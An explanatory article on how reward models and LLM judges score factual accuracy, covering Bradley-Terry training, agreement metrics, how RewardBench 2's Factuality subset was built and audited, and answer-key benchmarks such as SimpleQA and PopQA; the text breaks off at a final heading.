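# Testing reward models on factual accuracy

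## Reward models, judges and factual accuracy

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and scores the response. Developers use the scores to train the language model that writes the responses, called the policy, or to choose among several of its responses. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes in three stages: developers fine-tune a model on example answers, train a reward model on people's rankings of responses, and then train the policy to earn higher scores.

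A reward model's score has to reflect many qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and whether the response followed the instructions. When a response makes a factual claim, the score should also depend on whether the claim is true. Accuracy is hard to score because the reward model is usually a language model itself and may not have learned the relevant fact.

Take a question from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*: which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? The answer is Oasis. Suppose a policy produces four responses:

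- "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk."
- "The Smiths played their first gig at the Boardwalk."
- "I think it was Oasis, but I'm not certain."
- "I don't know."

Most people would score the plain correct answer highest and The Smiths lowest. The other two responses are harder to rank. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on training models to be factual, sorts outputs by whether the model has the knowledge to answer and by whether it answers correctly, answers incorrectly or refuses. It aims for more correct answers when the model has the knowledge and more refusals when it does not. By that standard, the same words, "I don't know", are a good response only when the model lacks the fact. Choosing between Oasis and The Smiths seems easier, but only for a judge (any model that evaluates responses) that has the fact, because both sentences are fluent and differ only in the name of the band.

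### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. A labeller marks one of two responses to a prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. The labeller may be a person, a language model or an automatic check against a known answer. One dataset the researchers train on contains 270,000 such pairs, labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

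The reward model has to turn these comparisons into a score for each response on its own. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for a prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

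Here $r$ is the score. If the reward model gives 2.0 to the Oasis answer and 0.5 to The Smiths, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that the labeller chooses Oasis is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose Oasis, the loss is 0.20. If the labeller chose The Smiths, the loss is 1.70, and training raises the score of The Smiths, the false answer, and lowers the score of Oasis, the true one.

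The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 0.82. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure. There is therefore no score above which a response counts as true. If answers to two different questions get different scores, the higher-scoring answer isn't necessarily more likely to be right, because training never compared the two answers.

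The labels also carry little information. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective contains only the labeller's choice, not the quality that decided it. If the Oasis answer was also better written, the pair supports "prefer true answers" and "prefer good prose" equally, and only the pattern across many pairs can separate the two.

### Scalar models and generative judges

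A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Developers typically build one by adding a linear layer to a fine-tuned language model, which converts the model's final internal state into the score. A generative judge writes text instead. *CAMEL* (2026) defines it as a model that receives a question and two replies, writes out a judgment, and ends with a verdict of A or B. In other set-ups, the judge rates a single response. Malik and colleagues tested generative models on picking the best of four responses and on rating each response separately, and reported whichever method worked better for each model.

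Scalar models are stable and take little computation, but they give a score without explaining it. A generative judge writes a judgment that a person can read and check, which takes more computation the longer the judgment is. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the two to get some of the benefit of written judgments with less computation. Neither design supplies missing facts, so a generative judge that lacks the relevant fact can still write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

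### What developers do with the scores

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter policy and used each of 113 reward models to select the best one. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct. If a policy correctly names Oasis in 30% of its samples, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 is correct is 1 − 0.7^16, or 99.7%. But on average about eleven of the 16 do not name Oasis, and the user gets one of these if the reward model scores it above every correct answer.

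In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy. It writes responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise, averaged over the training prompts, as

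$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\right] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, and the KL term is a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that training started from. The score is a proxy. Behind it the theory assumes a ground-truth reward that developers want to raise but cannot observe. If the reward model prefers The Smiths to Oasis, best-of-N sampling returns a wrong answer to one user, whereas reinforcement learning makes that answer more probable for everyone who asks afterwards.

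### Factuality, groundedness and what a model knows

Factuality is whether a response's claims are true, and groundedness is whether a document given to the judge supports them. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the document is an old fanzine that wrongly says The Smiths. The answer "The Smiths" is then grounded but false, while "Oasis" is true but ungrounded. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination in Arabic, also defines its terms so that a claim can lack support in the context and still be correct.

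Many authors use "faithfulness" to mean groundedness. Others, according to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), use it for whether a written explanation reflects the model's internal reasoning, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without its definition. The exact wording of a criterion also matters. The grading criteria in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) lower a response's faithfulness score if a claim cannot be verified from the supplied text, but lower its factuality score only if a claim conflicts with established knowledge. An invented detail that the judge knows nothing about would therefore probably pass the factuality criterion, because the judge would find no conflict.

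A judge with no document to consult relies on parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state or recognise without looking anything up. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test of this knowledge, the LAMA probe. The probe turned facts, such as Dante's birthplace, into sentences with a word missing and checked how highly a model ranked the correct word. Models often recognise facts they fail to recall, so a fact counts as a knowledge gap only if the model neither recalls nor recognises it.

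Recall, recognition and comparison are easy to confuse. Recall means producing the answer "Oasis" from the question alone. Recognition means seeing "Oasis" and judging it true. Comparison means checking a response against an answer key that already contains "Oasis".

Calderon and colleagues compared how well 13 language models recall and recognize 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the next words. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Under ordinary questioning, however, frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered without reasoning at length first, and 11–12% when they could. Reversing a question also lowered recall, from 82.9% to 74% for GPT-5. But reverse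 questions were no harder than direct ones in a multiple-choice version, where the models only had to pick out the right answer.

That is encouraging for reward models, since judging is mostly recognition. However, a multiple-choice question shows the true answer, as a preference pair usually does, while a reward model that scores "The Smiths" on its own has no "Oasis" to compare it with. Wikipedia also favours fairly prominent facts. Evidence from smaller models is weaker still. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that models with almost no recall of some book authors and company founders still preferred the right name to a random wrong one, but the paper's floor for that preference is 50%, the rate expected by chance.

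The same experiments are relevant to the choice between scalar and generative judges. When the models that Calderon and colleagues class as optimised for thinking reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Generative judges can reason like this before judging an answer, unlike ordinary scalar models. The experiments did not test whether the gain carries over from answering questions to judging answers.

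A judge needs much less knowledge when it has an answer key, and it can grade very well without knowing any of the facts being tested. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language model with the target answer in its prompt agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of responses to single-answer questions and 99.3% of responses to questions with several answers. Answer keys also help human graders. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, two of the authors did not need legal expertise to grade answers reliably because they had the official answer beside each one.

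### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

The usual measure for a reward model is accuracy, the share of comparisons that it ranks correctly. If it scores the true response above the false one in 70 of 100 pairs, its accuracy is 70%, where guessing would give 50%. The baseline depends on the format. RewardBench 2 mostly asks for the one correct response among four, so guessing gives 25%, and 70% there is a considerably better result than 70% on pairs. A judge that beats any single false response 80% of the time would, if those contests were independent, beat all three only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. (They are not quite independent, since the true response keeps the same score throughout.)

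Accuracy doesn't measure margins, so a true answer that outscores a false one by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 3. Razin and colleagues prove that in reinforcement learning, even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write.

For judges that label single answers as correct or incorrect, researchers often report agreement with human raters. Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect rater 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) gives the formula:

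$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The judge that approves everything has $p_o = p_e = 0.9$ and a kappa of 0. *Beyond Case Law* supplies a real case, a language-model judge against human raters on GPT-4o's answers:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
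| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge marked 62.1% correct and the humans 72.0%, so chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or 55.3%. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), about 0.74. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators and 0.792 for GPT-4.1 as a judge, though kappas from different tasks are only loosely comparable. Kappa also doesn't distinguish mistakes that are too strict from those that are too lenient, and this judge was too strict far more often. It accepted about 3% of the answers that humans marked incorrect, the kind of error that would reward a policy for false statements.

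### What a label can carry

Accuracy and kappa both measure a judge against labels, but a preference label or a score can carry only the factual information that its labeller had. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are judgments, not ground truth, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. For example, a labeller who has never heard of the Boardwalk and does not look it up will choose between Oasis and The Smiths on tone or at random, so the resulting label contains no information about which band is correct.

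Suppose the labeller has the relevant fact for 60% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest. Then 80% of the labels (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) favour the truth. If the labeller leans towards confident falsehoods and picks the true response in only 30% of the uncertain pairs, the share drops to 72%. The drop is modest, but the errors are now systematic, which is a bigger problem. Random errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, while errors that follow tone train the reward model to favour confidence, and more data of the same kind strengthens that preference.

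A reward model may plausibly judge facts more accurately than its labeller, up to a point, because it can draw on knowledge stored in its own parameters. If the labels favour the truth wherever the labeller knew the fact, training might teach the model a general preference for true statements that extends to facts the labeller didn't know. That preference can't help with facts the reward model doesn't know either, and every pair the labeller got wrong works against it. Tests of reward models are also limited by what their labellers know. RewardBench 2 takes its factuality labels from two language models and keeps a label only when they agree, so a false statement that both accept can enter the benchmark as the correct answer unless a spot check catches it.

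## RewardBench 2's test of factual accuracy

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six groups. One group, Factuality, tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one accurate response out of four. The other five cover maths, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions, and questions with several equally good answers. The original RewardBench, from 2024, had no factuality group.

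### Building the questions

Malik and colleagues used 475 real user questions for Factuality. Most of the benchmark's prompts come from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Reward models may have trained on public prompts, so unreleased ones make a fairer test. The researchers also compared the prompts with twenty common benchmarks and found no overlap.

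Nine language models, ranging from small open models such as Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote responses. They answered some prompts normally, and false statements in these responses are natural errors. They also answered prompts with an added instruction to make subtle factual mistakes, and the resulting mistakes are induced errors.

The labels came from two other steps:

1. GPT-4o judged each response as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones.
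2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read all four and picked the most accurate. If it picked a different response from the one GPT-4o had accepted, the researchers discarded the item.

The second step removed about 30% of the items. The researchers spot-checked some of the rest by hand. A reward model gets a point when it scores the accepted response above the other three, so guessing gives 25%. (In the main text, Malik and colleagues describe the check more simply, as two models labelling each response independently. The steps above follow their appendix, which has more detail.)

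One item asks for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. The accepted response describes them correctly. The three rejected responses include these claims:

- Test cricket awards a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes.
- Each innings in Test cricket has a time limit of 90 minutes.
- Both Test teams play at least four innings each. (In fact each team bats at most twice.)

Much of the text around the mistakes is true. The response with the 90-minute limit also correctly states that each team has two innings with no limit on overs. A judge therefore has to find a false claim among true ones, often deep in a long response, whereas the whole answer in the Oasis example was one claim. Some mistakes also take more knowledge to reject than others. Someone who has never watched cricket might doubt the bat-smacking bonus but accept the 90-minute limit, because it sounds like a real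 rule.

Malik and colleagues count 213 natural and 269 system-prompted completions in the final subset, or 482 in total, seven more than the 475 prompts they report elsewhere. They don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect any of the results below.

### Labelling by agreement

Requiring two labellers to agree removes many wrong labels, but how many depends on whether the labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose there are 100 false responses and each labeller catches 80 of them. If their misses are independent, both miss a given response with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so 4 of the 100 pass as true. If the labellers tend to miss the same responses, more get through:

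| | Both catch it: kept as false | One catches it: dropped | Neither catches it: kept as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Overlapping misses | 72 | 16 | 12 |

If the labellers' misses are independent, 4 of the 68 remaining responses (6%) have the wrong label, compared with 12 of 84 (14%) if the misses overlap. When misses overlap, the labellers agree more often and the researchers discard less data, but the labels are worse. A low discard rate could therefore mean either that both labellers are very good or that they tend to miss the same things.

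This toy case simplifies the real procedure, in which Claude compared four responses instead of checking each one separately. Claude's agreement with GPT-4o shows only that Claude considers the accepted response the most accurate of the four. The accepted response could still contain mistakes, and a rejected response could be entirely true but less complete. The evidence that the three rejected responses are false comes mostly from GPT-4o.

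A 30% discard rate means that the two models agreed on about 70% of items. If Claude had picked at random, they would have agreed on 25%. Applying the kappa formula from the previous section gives (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.6. That is decent agreement, but well short of what an answer key should have. Because the researchers dropped the items on which the two models disagreed, the remaining items are also easier than the original pool, at least for models like GPT-4o and Claude.

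Facts that neither labeller knows are the hardest problem. If both labellers picked one of the four responses at random, they would agree on a quarter of such items, and the label they agreed on would be right only a quarter of the time. But models rarely guess at random. If both prefer the more confident or more detailed response, they will agree more often, and more of these items will enter the benchmark with labels that reflect that preference. In either case, the benchmark cannot reliably test knowledge of facts that neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew, and a reward model that knows such a fact can lose a point for preferring the correct response.

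### An audit of the labels

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, which Land helped build. They ran 114 models on the benchmarks and searched for questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, because stronger models should usually agree with a correct label more often.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, turns this idea into a curve for each item. The probability that model $m$ agrees with the label on item $i$ is

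$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's overall ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the curve runs from a floor $c_i$ for very weak models to a ceiling $d_i$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted every item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. A ceiling of 0 produces a curve that falls as ability rises. When the falling curve fits the results better, the item is probably mislabeled.

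The method flagged 37 of the 380 items (10%) in Land and Bikel's version of the Factuality subset. They then read the 20 with the strongest signal and judged about half to be mislabeled. The others were judgement calls or false alarms. About ten wrong labels in 380 would lower a perfect judge's score by roughly three points, which is much less than the gap between the best published scores and 100.

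Some of the items Land and Bikel describe show how labellers can agree and still be wrong. One prompt asks for a detailed comparison of the specifications of a 1985 and a 1988 PDA (a handheld electronic organiser). GPT-4o and Claude accepted a response that names the wrong processor and describes an eight-line display on a device that had a single line. A rejected response had the specifications right, although for models from slightly different years. Land and Bikel class this item as subjective because neither response fully answers the question. But for a test of factual accuracy, accepting invented specifications is a serious failure, and the facts are obscure enough that both labellers could easily have missed the errors.

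In another item, the assistant must tick the true statements in a list of five. The accepted response and the strongest rejected one tick the same statements, all correctly. The only difference is that the accepted one adds explanations, so at least one response that the benchmark labels false is true.

A third item shows that accuracy and helpfulness can conflict. The prompt is "Describe frozen Venusian planet", and the accepted response explains that Venus is extremely hot. Land and Bikel call the label wrong because the user clearly wanted an imaginary frozen Venus, which a rejected response describes. The accepted response is still accurate. A judge that ranks the imaginary description higher loses a point on a factuality test, although preferring that description for its helpfulness is reasonable.

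The audit has the same weakness as the labels, because it also relies on models. If the strongest models make the same factual error as GPT-4o and Claude, they will agree with the wrong label, the curve will rise, and the audit will not flag the item. The audit can also raise false alarms when strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. The 10% of items it flagged are therefore candidates for review, and the true share of wrong labels could be higher or lower.

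### Natural and induced errors

Malik and colleagues tried building the subset with only natural errors, with only induced errors, and with both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models, and they concluded that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. They included both kinds because using only natural errors would have left fewer items. They also found no clear difference in difficulty when all four responses came from the same model.

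The way natural errors arise may explain why they are harder to detect. A model instructed to insert a mistake usually starts from something it has learned and changes it, so the result conflicts with what a similar judge has learned. A natural error often occurs because the model hasn't learned the fact or has learned something false, and a judge trained on much the same text may have the same gap. Induced errors could also leave traces in the writing, such as an oddly specific detail, that a judge can detect without having learned the fact. Malik and colleagues did not test these explanations.

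This matters because policies normally make natural errors. By the appendix's count, 56% of the subset is induced, so the overall score probably overstates how well a reward model would do in practice. The paper doesn't report separate scores for the two kinds, but if, for example, a reward model scored 84.6% overall and 92% on the induced items, it would have scored only about 75% on the natural ones.

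Even the natural items leave out some of the most important errors, because a false statement that both labellers judge accurate can't appear among the rejected responses. GPT-4o also wrote some of the responses that it later judged, so it may have labelled some of its own errors as accurate.

Land and Bikel describe the subset differently, as accurate GPT-4o responses and induced GPT-4o errors, with no natural errors. The RewardBench 2 paper lists nine models for the subset and gives counts for both natural and induced errors, so its account is more likely to be right.

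### Why an 8-billion-parameter model beats a frontier judge

The table gives Factuality scores for some of the models that Malik and colleagues tested, along with each model's average across all six groups. The general-purpose models were released in 2025, and newer versions have since replaced them.

| Model | Type | Factuality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Generative, trained to judge | 87.2 | 82.1 |
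| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | General-purpose | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General-purpose | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General-purpose | 67.4 | 77.7 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher than Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It led Claude Opus 4 by 1.9 points, or about nine of the 475 questions. A score near 85% on 475 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance. Its lead of about 43 questions over Gemini 2.5 Pro is very unlikely to be due to chance.

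It seems odd for a small model to do this well, since large models generally store more facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is a clue. This model made the second check, so it had already picked the accepted response as the most accurate of the four on every item in the subset. Yet it got only 73.3% when Malik and colleagues tested it as a judge. Its knowledge can't have changed between the two tasks, so the difference must come from how the researchers asked, randomness in its answers, or both. As a labeller it had to find the most accurate response, while as a judge it had to pick the best response or rate each one from 1 to 10.

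A judge looking for the best response overall may choose one with a factual mistake because it is better in other ways. Land and Bikel found a Factuality item, a request for ten flashcards on genetics and bioinformatics, on which every generative model in their panel disagreed with the label. The accepted response is more accurate but ignores the flashcard format, while the rejected one follows the format but misstates the purpose of two standard tools. Their prompt told judges to consider instruction-following and helpfulness as well as accuracy, so the models may have detected the mistakes and still preferred the flashcards. Some of the gap between frontier judges and trained reward models therefore probably comes from differences in how they weigh accuracy against other qualities.

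Ties are a further problem with ratings, because generative judges often give several responses the same number. Malik and colleagues awarded half a point when the accepted response tied with one other for first place, and less for larger ties. Reporting only each model's better method limits the effect of ties. They account for about 2% of results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database of results from 188 models on RewardBench 2, but the rate may be higher among generative judges.

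Training for the task also helps, and this seems to hold for both scalar and generative models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that scalar models do better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gain little from growing to 70 billion, whereas generative models improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) notes that most of the top models on benchmarks like RewardBench are scalar. On Factuality, however, the top model in the table is a generative model of 72 billion parameters that its developers trained specifically to judge.

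None of this explains why Skywork-Reward-V2 did so much better than other small models. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the highest Factuality score they list for these is 75.4. Skywork-Reward-V2 also uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model but scored 9.2 points higher. Both started with similar stored knowledge, so most of that gain must come from training. Skywork's developers used about 40 million preference pairs, while Malik and colleagues used at most 350,000 for theirs.

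Some of the gain may be specific to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel checked how often reward models agreed with labels that their method had flagged as wrong. Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with 78%, compared with 38% for other reward models. A model that has learned what makes responses accurate should not agree with wrong labels unusually often. This could happen if the model's training data overlapped with the benchmark, or if its developers chose data and model versions based on public benchmark scores. Land and Bikel couldn't distinguish between these explanations because Skywork has not released the training data for this model. They treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination.

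The 78% figure combines results from several preference benchmarks, so the effect on Factuality alone is unknown. If the effect were the same on Factuality, the extra 40 points of agreement on the 20 most suspicious of the 380 items would add about 2.1 points to the score. That is roughly the size of the lead over Claude Opus 4, but far too small to explain the lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Reliable Factuality scores from 2026 are scarce. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 88.2 for a model it calls only "Scalar RM" and names no paper, so readers can't check how the score was obtained. Stanford AIMS Lab lists RewardBench 2 as not yet saturated, meaning the best models still have room to improve.

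### Training on different preferences

Comparing finished reward models is difficult because they differ in so many ways. Malik and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, training reward models from the same base models on two sets of preferences. The Tulu set is the collection of 270,000 GPT-4o-labelled pairs mentioned in the previous section. The Skywork set has 80,000 pairs, which its developers selected from existing preference datasets. (This is an earlier and much smaller collection than the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2.) The Factuality scores were:

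| Base model | Tulu preferences | Skywork preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 11.4 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 72.6 | 63.2 | 9.4 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 72.4 | 60.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 12.9 |

The first three base models come from successive stages of one model's training. Tulu preferences gave the higher score on every base model, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. Each score comes from the version with the best average across all six groups, so small differences may partly reflect which version the researchers selected. But a gap this consistent is hard to attribute to luck.

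The preference labels affect the Factuality score more than model size does. With both preference sets, the reward model on Llama 70B Instruct scored 81.3 and the one on Llama 8B Instruct scored 74.3, a gain of 7 points for nearly nine times as many parameters. For the Tulu models, the gain was 7.5 points. A larger model presumably stores more facts, but the labels have at least as much influence on whether the reward model uses them.

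The Skywork preferences produced better scores than the Tulu preferences on safety and much better scores on staying on topic (93.7 against 71.3 on Tulu 8B SFT). The Skywork reward model also had a higher average across the six groups on each of the five base models, by between 0.8 and 4 points. Someone who chose by that average would have picked the model that was worse at recognising accurate answers. Combining the two sets of preferences kept most of the benefit of each, with Factuality scores between 73.3 and 76.4.

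The obvious explanation is that reward models learn more about accuracy from the Tulu preferences, but Malik and colleagues did not test another possibility. GPT-4o both chose the winners in the Tulu preferences and labelled the Factuality subset. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices may learn GPT-4o's standard of accuracy, including its mistakes and stylistic biases, and then score well because the benchmark's labels reflect the same standard. Claude's check would remove some of these mistakes and biases, but not those the two models share.

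Other differences between the sets could also matter. The Tulu set is more than three times as large, and Malik and colleagues found that training on only part of either set reduced performance. Some of its responses came from Tulu models, which also generated some of the Factuality responses, and reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. However, the gap is also large on Qwen and Llama, so this preference can't fully explain it. A direct test would be to relabel the same Tulu pairs using another model or a group of people, train on the new labels, and see whether the lead on Factuality shrinks. Testing the existing models against an answer key would also help, because the scores would not depend on GPT-4o's judgements.

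### Predicting best-of-16 performance

A benchmark score is useful if it predicts how a reward model performs when developers use it. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores do so with the best-of-16 experiment from the previous section, in which 113 reward models each chose among responses from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The prompts came from seven existing tests covering maths, coding, reasoning, instruction-following, open-ended chat and factual recall.

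Across the 113 models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result. (A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.) Of the six groups, Factuality correlated most strongly with the best-of-16 results. Malik and colleagues find this encouraging and suggest that recognising hallucinations helps in many kinds of task.

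The correlation between the benchmark average and the best-of-16 result partly depends on including some very bad reward models. The paper gives individual results for 17 models, three of which scored below 45 on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues deliberately made some reward models bad by reversing the preferences in their training data. The correlation is about 0.92 across all 17 models and about 0.66 without the three weakest. The benchmark is thus very good at identifying broken reward models but only moderately good at ranking decent ones, which are the models developers usually have to choose between.

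The same results give some support to the claim about Factuality. Two of the 17 reward models started from Tulu 8B SFT and were trained only on Skywork preferences. They averaged 66.7 and 65.6 on the benchmark but reached 50.0 and 49.2 with best-of-16 sampling. Two others started from the same base model and were trained only on Tulu preferences. They averaged 60.0 but reached 53.6 and 52.2. The overall average therefore ranked the two pairs in the wrong order. The Factuality score would probably have ranked them correctly, since Tulu preferences led by a wide margin on Factuality in the controlled comparison. Four models are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a high score for safety or staying on topic doesn't make up for weak judgement of accuracy.

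Land and Bikel's audit seems to conflict with the finding of Malik and colleagues. Of the 32 groups of questions in the audit, Factuality had the weakest link between a model's overall ability and its success on individual items. Wrong labels could weaken this link, and so could a real difference between knowing facts and being good at other tasks. The two findings are compatible, because noise in single items tends to cancel out over hundreds of them. Land and Bikel also used almost entirely general-purpose models, while Malik and colleagues compared reward models.

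The most surprising result is that PopQA, a test made of short factual questions, correlated less with RewardBench 2 than most of the other tests did. One would expect a factuality benchmark to predict performance on PopQA especially well. Malik and colleagues point out that PopQA also correlates less with the other six tests, and conclude that it has less in common with other skills. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a test of factual recall should have so little in common with a test of factual accuracy.

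Two further explanations seem plausible, though nobody has tested them on these data. First, if an 8-billion-parameter policy hasn't learned an obscure fact, all 16 of its responses may be wrong, and then a good reward model does no better than a bad one. Second, the tests may measure different abilities. A reward model can reject many of the false responses in the Factuality subset because something in a long answer is implausible or contradicts facts the model has learned. A wrong name given in reply to a short question contains no such clues, so the reward model must have learned that particular fact.

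The correlation of 0.87 comes from a fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice of reward model to make much difference. The correlation also applies only to best-of-N sampling, since the benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well.

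## Tests with answer keys, and how language models are tested

RewardBench 2 takes its factuality labels from two language models, so it cannot reliably test facts that neither has learned. Most factuality benchmarks for language models use an answer key instead. People or a database supply the correct answers in advance, so the questions can cover facts that no model has learned.

### Where the keys come from

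OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, has 4,326 short questions. The contractors who wrote them had to choose questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second contractor answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched. RewardBench 2 also relies on two labellers agreeing, but SimpleQA's labellers were people who could search the web, so they could find the right answer even when neither knew the subject. A third contractor answered 1,000 of the questions, and OpenAI estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the benchmark had wrong or ambiguous answers.

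Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions selected from SimpleQA, in 2025. They removed the near-duplicates and wrong answers they found, improved the balance of topics, and revised the grading instructions.

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that people often answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Its answer key lists both true and false answers to each question.

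PopQA, from 2023, takes its answer key from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It turns about 14,000 of these facts into questions, using templates such as "What is this person's occupation?" It also records how often people view each subject's Wikipedia page, so researchers can compare results for famous and obscure subjects.

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, from December 2025, tests models with and without search. The closed-book part, FACTS Parametric, has trivia-style questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. FACTS Search gives every model the same search tool. FACTS Grounding supplies documents and tests groundedness. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the closed-book part and 83.8% on the search part, but the two parts use different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much search helps.

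The company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from authoritative sources.

The benchmarks also score abstention differently. Suppose model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right, while model B declines 50 questions and gets 35 of the other 50 right:

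| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct (PopQA, FACTS) | 40% | 35% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 40% | 47% |
| TruthfulQA's truthfulness score | 40% | 85% |
| AA-Omniscience Index | −20 | +20 |

Which model counts as more factual depends on the scoring rule. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which are 35% and 70% for model B. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could score 100% by never answering, though a separate informativeness score would show this. The AA-Omniscience Index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention.

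### What the grader has to know

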